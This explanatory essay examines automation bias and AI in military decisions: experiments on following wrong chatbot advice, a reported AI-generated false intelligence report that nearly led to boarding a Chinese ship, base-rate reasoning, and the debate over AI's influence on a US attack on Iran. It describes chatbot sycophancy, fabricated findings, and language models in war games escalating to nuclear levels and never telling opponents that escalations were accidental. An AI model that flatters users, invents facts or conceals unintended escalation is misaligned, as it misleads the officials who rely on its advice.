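| First experiment, AI available | 77.0 | about 51 | about 26 |
| Third experiment, no AI | 77.5 | about 53 | about 25 |
| Third experiment, AI available | 82.2 | about 56 | about 26 |

On these figures, people were very overconfident without any AI, and the chatbot added about six points to their overconfidence in one experiment and about one in the other. The third experiment, in which people rated their confidence after each puzzle, is more worrying. They answered 74 per cent of the puzzles correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 38 per cent when it was set to be wrong, but were about equally confident in both cases. A commander who felt equally sure of good and bad advice would not know when to ask for a second opinion.

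The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made participants less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often with it (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, however, time pressure raised the odds that people would follow wrong advice rather than successfully correct it. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from almost no effect to a tenfold increase. The odds rose partly because more of the people who rejected the chatbot's answer under pressure then gave a wrong answer of their own. A deadline may therefore do as much damage by making people worse at correcting the chatbot as by making them more likely to follow it.

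Rewards combined with immediate feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the others. Targeting officers seldom get feedback this quickly, and they may never get it if nobody checks the results of a strike.

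### Spotting enemy aircraft

An earlier paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

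Participants gave an answer first, then usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and they read whether the adviser had finished its testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Self-confidence also mattered. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Self-confidence can therefore protect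 against automation bias, but too much of it leads people to reject good advice.

The curve measures how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking a tested system's advice, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been reasonable.

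### From cadets to commanders

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that wrong AI advice misled the cadets about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not. They were more excited about AI than the civilians but less likely to think it more accurate than people.

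This is good news for the Pentagon, but it rests on only 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong advice. The study acknowledges that military training may not explain the difference between cadets and civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and the cadets volunteered for a little course credit.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a much more common error than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because of how the trials seem to have been counted. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 524 times in total, and the analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include many in which a cadet was already right and the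 AI agreed. This problem does not undermine the comparison between the groups. The cadets were better at the task, so they had more right answers that wrong advice could lead them to abandon.

Cadets are students, while the people who approve strikes have decades of experience, which might make them harder to fool or just surer of themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI in the US military, and say his earlier work with Robert Sparrow found cautious views about how forces should use and oversee it. But a survey of trust can't show whether a tired officer would notice a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues call their own study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so how serving commanders behave remains an open question.

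Civilian experiments leave out several conditions of command that could matter. People solving puzzles work alone, and nobody dies if they are wrong. A general has a staff who may correct him or may all defer to the same AI output. The puzzle-solvers also choose whether to consult the chatbot, whereas an officer may receive its output without asking for it or knowing that it came from AI. None of the experiments measured errors of omission, which may be harder for a commander to discover than other errors.

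Institutions can also produce the same behaviour even when the operator has no bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures direct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures, not with the operator who follows them. An experiment on individuals would not detect this effect.

### The Chinese ship

A false intelligence report prepared using AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, showing how one person's reliance on AI can make other people confident in false information. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

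The intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest came from the Hawaii headquarters of US special operations forces in the Pacific. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

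The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the US military. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and aircraft took off. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, as AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its use of secret databases suggests a government system, unless the analyst supplied that material himself. The accounts also don't identify the real cargo or the ship's destination. One of the sources said that the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about how Beijing would have responded to a boarding, and China might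 only have protested.

If the account is right, automation bias and overconfidence occurred in different people. The analyst showed automation bias by accepting the chatbot's answer without adequate checking. The officers who prepared the boarding may not have known that a machine was involved, in which case they showed no automation bias. They trusted a kind of document that had usually been reliable, and were more confident in this one than they should have been.

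### Who could have stopped it

The analyst contributed most directly. By 2026 anyone who used chatbots for work had reason to know that they make things up, and an accusation about nuclear weapons called for care. He could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest or asked someone who knew about cargo. How much blame he deserves depends partly on what his superiors told him. If they gave him the chatbot and urged him to use it without training him to check its answers, they share the blame.

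The chatbot's developers could not have known about this ship, but they could have foreseen errors of this kind. They could have made the system show which document supported each claim, which might have exposed the mistake quickly. A government buyer could have demanded the same feature. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so users had little reason to think a government tool's answers were safer.

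The second use of AI did more damage than the first because the formatted report misled everyone who received it, while a wrong answer in a chat window would have misled one analyst. The analyst could have disclosed the chatbot's role, and any supervisor who approved the report could have asked where the identification came from. Experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the results. Leaders who pushed AI into intelligence work before agreeing on a verification standard could foresee that false information would get through.

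The officers who prepared the boarding could not have foreseen this particular error if the report's origin was hidden. But intelligence was often wrong before chatbots existed, and the officers had a duty to verify it before using force. Cargo ships are slow, so they probably had time to ask for a second source before any aircraft took off, unless the ship was about to reach port.

Whoever eventually checked deserves credit, but nobody has said publicly what prompted the check. If the procedures required a check before every boarding, the safeguard worked, though alarmingly late. If one officer checked because they happened to feel uneasy, the United States was lucky, and the people who designed the procedures bear more of the blame.

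### One illicit cargo in a thousand

The officers might have been more sceptical if they had considered how rare such cargoes are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cargo in 1,000 is illicit and that a tool is right 95 per cent of the time on both illicit and innocent ones. An analyst runs it on 100,000 cargoes:

- 100 are illicit, and the tool flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are innocent, and the tool wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, which is 4,995.
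- Of the 5,090 flagged cargoes, only 95 are illicit, or about 1.9 per cent.

A positive report from this tool is therefore wrong about 98 times in 100, although the tool is "95 per cent accurate". The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(illicit | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

An officer who hears "95 per cent accurate" and feels 95 per cent sure that the ship is carrying nuclear components is overconfident by about 93 percentage points. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because the officer ignores how common such cargo is.

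Human analysts with the same error rates would be wrong just as often. The result also depends on why anyone looked at the ship. If good intelligence had already narrowed the search to a group in which one cargo in 20 was illicit, a positive result would be right half the time. Further checks help a great deal, provided that they are independent:

| Positive results from independent checks | If 1 cargo in 1,000 is illicit | If 1 cargo in 20 is illicit |
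|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 50% |
| Two | 27% | 95% |
| Three | 87% | 99.7% |

Asking the same chatbot twice does not count as two checks, because whatever caused an error the first time will probably cause one again. Using AI to format the report added no evidence either, so the probability should not have changed. But the report probably looked to its readers like the work of several people who had each examined the evidence.

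Unlike the tool in this example, a real chatbot has no single accuracy figure, so the officers could not have done the calculation exactly. But they could have asked how often reports of nuclear cargo turn out to be true, and whether any other evidence pointed to the ship.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems have had the same problem for decades, because real attacks are far rarer than faults. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert.

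As in the case of the Chinese ship, false information reached people in a form they normally trusted, and aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered its origin. But NORAD's officers had sensors that did not depend on the faulty display, and they routinely checked them immediately. The officers preparing to board the ship may have had no second source available, or may have thought of using one only at the end.

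Stanislav Petrov had less information when Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch on 26 September 1983, followed by four more. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also knew the satellite system was new and had faults. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

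Petrov later said that he had been far from certain and put the odds at about even, so he was neither biased towards the machine nor overconfident in himself. His reasoning resembled the cargo calculation, since he weighed the alarm against how unlikely such an attack was in the first place. It also helped that he knew which computer the warning came from, whereas the officers preparing the boarding may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

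### What AI adds to bad intelligence

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that there were poor intelligence officers long before AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and the dispute did not lead to war.

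Still, AI makes such mistakes easier. A standard intelligence report used to take some skill and effort to write, so a finished report was modest evidence that a trained person had worked through the material. Now an analyst can produce the same document in seconds from a claim he has not examined. Officers who keep treating the format as a sign of careful work will be overconfident, even if they are as careful as before.

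AI also increases the number of claims. At the error rates in the example, an analyst who studies 1,000 manifests by hand will raise about 50 false alarms, while software that processes 100,000 will raise about 5,000. There may be no more people to investigate them than before. Unless those people can identify the most likely cases, most alarms will either go unread or go forward unchecked. The triage trap can then make things worse, because software that ranks the alarms may put the most alarming one at the top and leave out the innocent explanations.

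A separate AI system could do some of the checking by comparing a ship's manifest with the ship's past voyages and the known uses of each material, then listing reasons to doubt the first system's finding. This would help only if the second system used different evidence from the first and a person had time to read those reasons before the aircraft took off.

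## Can AI advice shape the decision to go to war?

The false report on the Chinese ship nearly led to one boarding. A president considering war reads many reports, some contradictory, and may debate them for weeks, so the influence of any one AI output is harder to trace. Much depends on whether the software supplied a fact, forecast an opponent's response or recommended an attack.

### Facts, forecasts and recommendations

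A factual claim can influence a leader without his noticing. If a president reads that missiles are on their launchers, he and his advisers will argue about how to respond, and may never learn that software identified the missiles. A forecast is easier to question because everyone knows it might be wrong, but it bears directly on whether a war looks worthwhile. Suppose a president will attack if he thinks the chance of success is above 40 per cent. A forecast that raises his estimate from 30 to 50 per cent changes his decision, while one that raises it from 60 to 80 per cent only makes him more comfortable with a decision he would have made anyway.

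A recommendation is the most visible kind of AI advice, and a leader who reads one can reject it. AI advice may have more effect lower in the chain of command, if staff stop developing the options that the software ranked last.

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine a system that does all of this. Some of its models monitor sensor data for signs such as missile launches, while others scan intelligence, news reports and transcripts for anomalies. The resulting threat analysis goes to the leader and to further models that suggest strategies. An early error could therefore appear in both the analysis and the strategy, and the two would seem to confirm each other. Assaad and Williams worry about subtle influence on the people involved, which is harder to trace than a leader declaring war because a machine told him to.

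Their article appeared a month before the attack on Iran. At the time, they knew of no AI being used to support decisions to resort to force, except indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. That is a large exception, since leaders base such decisions on intelligence.

### How Trump decided to attack Iran

The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) gives a detailed account of a White House meeting on 11 February with Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The account comes from two *New York Times* journalists, Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman, who were reporting for a book. The organisers kept the meeting small to prevent leaks. Vice-President JD Vance was in Azerbaijan and could not get back in time, and other senior cabinet members did not know about it.

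According to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu’s*, Netanyahu told Trump that the United States and Israel could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks. He predicted that Iran would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz and would probably be unable to hit American assets in neighbouring countries. He also said the regime was ripe for collapse, with help from Kurdish fighters who could invade from Iraq.

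American officials challenged parts of the plan. It had four stages, beginning with killing the supreme leader and ending with a secular government, according to a summary in Particle.news' *How Netanyahu’s Pitch Led Trump to War With Iran*. US intelligence judged the first two goals feasible but a popular uprising and a change of government unrealistic. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called those scenarios farcical, and Ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran* reports that officials also used a cruder word. On 18 February military advisers warned of significant casualties and regional instability, according to Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran*.

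Few of these doubts turned into opposition. The Nightly's *All the President’s men* reports that few people in Trump's inner circle spoke against military action. Ara's *I think we have to do it* retells a version in which nobody wanted to confront the president, and his advisers let him know that whatever he decided would be right. He approved the operation the day before it began.

On this account, the most hopeful forecasts came from a foreign leader who had been pressing for strikes for months, and the flattery came from human advisers. AI may still have helped with the underlying intelligence. In late February the CIA learned that Khamenei and other senior officials would gather at a compound in Tehran. If AI helped to establish that, it could have affected the timing of the attack, and perhaps the decision itself, without forecasting or recommending anything.

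### AI in the planning before the war

Fortune (2026) reported on 3 March that the Pentagon had enlisted AI companies, including Anthropic from 2024, to speed up war planning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* describes how the Pentagon's use of AI expanded from managing battles to helping senior officials with scenario planning. Staff already had Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general portal, which Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) discussed in January. Also in January, US forces used Claude during the raid on Venezuela's president, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

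These reports establish that the tools were available, but not that Trump saw an AI forecast. An officer who used a model to draft a supply schedule helped plan the war without necessarily affecting whether it happened.

AI could also have influenced the decision by making a new kind of attack possible. Craig Jones, who studies the history of the kill chain, told Fortune that strikes of this speed and volume would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI. If so, Trump could choose an opening attack that earlier presidents could not, and he might have rejected a slower campaign. But Jones was describing how the strikes happened, and Trump might still have attacked in some other way without AI, as President Bush did in Iraq in 2003.

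### The flattery hypothesis

Some commentators suspect that AI encouraged the attack by giving planners the answers they wanted. ITnews, a Ukrainian outlet, presents this as a hypothesis and suggests that models in pre-war simulations may have predicted a quick collapse in Tehran, control of the strait within hours and minimal American losses. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its user instead of assessing the question on its merits.

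Sycophancy in AI systems is well documented. A study in *Science* tested 11 leading systems and found some sycophancy in all of them, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). A planner who asks how quickly the regime will fall once Khamenei is dead has already told the model that he expects it to fall. But the study was about chatbots that give people bad personal advice, and it cannot show what happened in Washington in February.

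Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that a model produced such a forecast before the attack and that the forecast reached someone with influence. ITnews cites no such output. It points to Maven's official status, press reports of AI in combat planning, and how far the war fell short of the hoped-for victory. But Maven gained that status in March, after the attack, and the war could have gone badly without any AI forecast.

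A stronger version of this claim appears online in Elektrine's post *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* The post quotes a website called House of Saud, which states as fact that AI simulations projected rapid regime collapse and that logistics models forecast securing the strait in 12 hours. The quoted passage names no document, model or official, so the claim is only a lead for investigators until a record supports it.

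Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian commander, offers a more careful explanation, arguing that AI systems can easily generate unwelcome scenarios, but that procedures built for efficiency push those scenarios into annexes that decision-makers never see. This resembles the triage trap but would be easier to test, because an investigator could search the annexes for a scenario in which Iran closed the strait. In this case, though, some unwelcome judgements did reach Trump, who brushed past the warnings about regime change, according to Particle.news.

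### Whether AI failed at strategy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, thinks it helped with operations in the Iran war but not with strategy. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, which he calls a "hot take", paraphrases a diplomat he overheard saying that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience and failed to anticipate its countermoves, although it had presumably used AI in its strategy. This does not surprise Marcus, who argues that generative AI has never had a robust model of the world and copes badly with situations unlike its past data. He adds that it flatters its users, and he can imagine senior Pentagon leaders succumbing to that.

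Much of this depends on the word "presumably", because if planners used AI for target lists but not for strategy, the war's strategic failures don't show how well AI does strategy. One of Marcus's readers commented that, just before the war, DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had put the odds of installing an acceptable Iranian government at basically zero. The anecdote is unverified, but a model asked a neutral question could well give lower odds of success than people who want to attack.

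Leaders have also misjudged wars without AI. Renic cites Vietnam, where American officials relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and underestimated their opponents' will to continue. Planners can also produce a flattering simulation without AI. Vadrot, a commentator who blames AI simulations for misjudging Iran, recalls Millennium Challenge, a 2002 Pentagon war game in which a retired general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the forces of a thinly disguised Iran. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception and sank sixteen American ships in the opening hours. The Pentagon stopped the exercise and replayed it with a scripted American victory.

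Overconfidence is so common among leaders who start wars that it is only weak evidence of AI involvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a president received flattering AI forecasts. If 90 per cent of leaders who start wars with such forecasts are overconfident, and 80 per cent of those without them are too, then learning that this president was overconfident should raise her estimate only to 22 per cent.

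### Payne's war games

Simulations can at least show how models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then picked an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had placed on a numerical scale. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not their numbers.

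| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning |
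| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached level 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. But the actions at levels 850 and 950 are only threats, so a game could count as nuclear use without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The highest level occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike.

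The other two cases came from accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a side picked an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the affected side learned that the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000.

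Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86 per cent, but this figure mostly reflects the odds that Payne set. The games included at least 268 nuclear-level actions, or about 13 each. At a 10 per cent risk per action, 13 actions would produce at least one accident about 75 per cent of the time, and at 15 per cent, about 88 per cent. More revealingly, none of the models told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had invited them in the prompts to consider doing so.

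Escalation can also be inadvertent, when a side misjudges how its opponent will respond. Payne did not count such cases, but some of his results are relevant. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won.

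GPT-5.2 also crossed the 450 mark in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its open-ended games. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a ministry that tested a model only without deadlines could misjudge how it would behave in a crisis. GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to confine its strikes to military targets, so Axios overstated that model's readiness when it reported that all three models seemed willing to use nuclear weapons "without reservations" in several scenarios.

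### From playing a leader to advising one

These results don't show what a human leader would do after getting a model's advice. In the games, a model's choice took effect immediately. A president can ignore advice, ask for a second opinion or wait a week, and he may be more aggressive than his advisers.

The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding usually meant losing territory.

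The scenarios were also extreme. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the models were told to consider "all options" because their regime faced destruction. By contrast, the United States did not face annihilation by Iran in February, when Trump was deciding whether to start a war. One of the two leaders the models played was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that behaved erratically may have been playing its role well. But Payne had each model play both leaders and found that its style persisted, which suggests that the role does not fully explain its behavior.

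Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) says the findings cannot be extrapolated to the real world and that a defence ministry would hopefully use better models. Payne himself expected newer versions, possibly with different behaviour, to replace these three models soon.

In a 2024 study of an imagined US-China crisis, which Payne summarises, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The study does not show what experts would do after reading a model's advice. To test that, researchers could give officials the same crisis scenario and randomly assign them to receive a model's advice, a human staff paper or neither.

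They would also need to separate hawkish advice from flattery. A hawkish model would push a reluctant president towards war, while a flattering one would tell him he was right to be reluctant. Payne's results therefore do little to support the idea that flattery led to the attack on Iran.

### Could AI improve the deliberation?

The philosopher Karina Vold asks whether AI could help in discussions about going to war. A small group of leaders and senior officers usually makes the decision, often when they are tired and frightened. When President Bush's advisers met on 12 September 2001, their eyes were puffy from lack of sleep. Senior commanders, who tell leaders what force can achieve, rely heavily on professional judgement and intuition, according to a study based on 30 interviews with NATO commanders and staff officers.

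Vold wants AI to sharpen that intuition rather than replace it. Software could compare more courses of action than a staff has time for, draw diagrams that help a commander picture the situation, and run alternative simulations that challenge the group's assumptions. A wearable device could warn an adviser that he is too exhausted to think clearly. She does not endorse deploying such systems and leaves others to weigh these benefits against risks such as automation bias.

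This kind of help would probably have been useful at the meeting on 11 February. A program could have compared Netanyahu's forecast about the strait with Iran's record of threats to close it, and listed what would have to be true for the forecast to be right. It could also have contradicted the president without the risk of dismissal that an adviser faces. But Trump already had a blunt dissent from the CIA about regime change. Better analysis helps a leader who wants to know whether he is wrong, but it may do little once he has made up his mind.

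### What a probability of success leaves out

Renic worries that even accurate estimates will displace moral and political judgement. Two just war principles seem well suited to forecasting software. One requires a reasonable prospect of success, and a newer one discourages limited strikes that are likely to escalate into open war. In both cases, the software appears to need only enough data to calculate a probability.

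But wars have no common measure of success. Renic gives the example of NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. Software would surely have correctly predicted a swift military victory. The Libyan state then fell apart, and slave markets later appeared on its coast. The forecast would have covered the military outcome but not what kind of peace the intervention was supposed to produce.

The same problem arises with Iran. Suppose a model had estimated a 90 per cent chance of killing Khamenei and a 5 per cent chance of installing a secular government. The "chance of success" would depend on which of these the president counted as success, and he could not settle that with any amount of data. Renic adds that morale, will and luck are hard to quantify, and that past wars may differ too much to be useful comparisons.

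Renic accepts that software might restrain panic or rage in a crisis, but he also fears action bias, the irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers, for example, tend to dive for a penalty when they could stay where they are. A screen full of possible strikes, each listed with a reassuringly low risk of escalation, could encourage the same habit in a president. Renic wants governments to leave time in the process for political, legal and moral argument, and to test for the points at which users lose the ability or inclination to override the system.

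Leaders can accept his argument and still use estimates. A president who refuses to estimate the risk that Iran will close the strait still acts on a guess about it. A sensible precaution would be to write down what he would count as success, and what he would give up for it, before anyone shows him an estimate.

### The records that would settle it

Four kinds of record would show whether AI influenced a particular decision to go to war:

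- **Prompts**, with their dates and the names of the people who wrote them. They would show whether planners asked what would happen or asked the model to support a plan they already favoured.
- **Outputs**, including discarded runs and annexes. An investigator who saw only the forecast in the final briefing could not tell whether the model had also produced gloomier ones.
- **Briefings**, in every draft. An investigator could follow a claim from a model's output to the page that the president saw, and check whether anyone had told him where it came from.
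- **Dissenting assessments**, such as the CIA's view of regime change. They would show what else he knew, and whether analysts softened their views after reading an AI forecast.

Trump reportedly signalled his approval during Netanyahu's presentation on 11 February. A forecast from the following week might have reassured him, but it could not have caused that first reaction. Even a complete file might not show what he would have done without the software. But it could rule out influence if it showed that no AI output, or claim based on one, had reached him or his advisers before he decided.

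Investigators could also test for flattery. They could ask the same model the planners' original question, a neutral version, and a version written as if the planners opposed the war. If the forecast changed with the asker's apparent wishes, the model was probably flattering its users. Investigators could not run such a controlled test on a human adviser. The test would work only if the Pentagon had kept the prompts and the exact version of the model, and in March it ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems.
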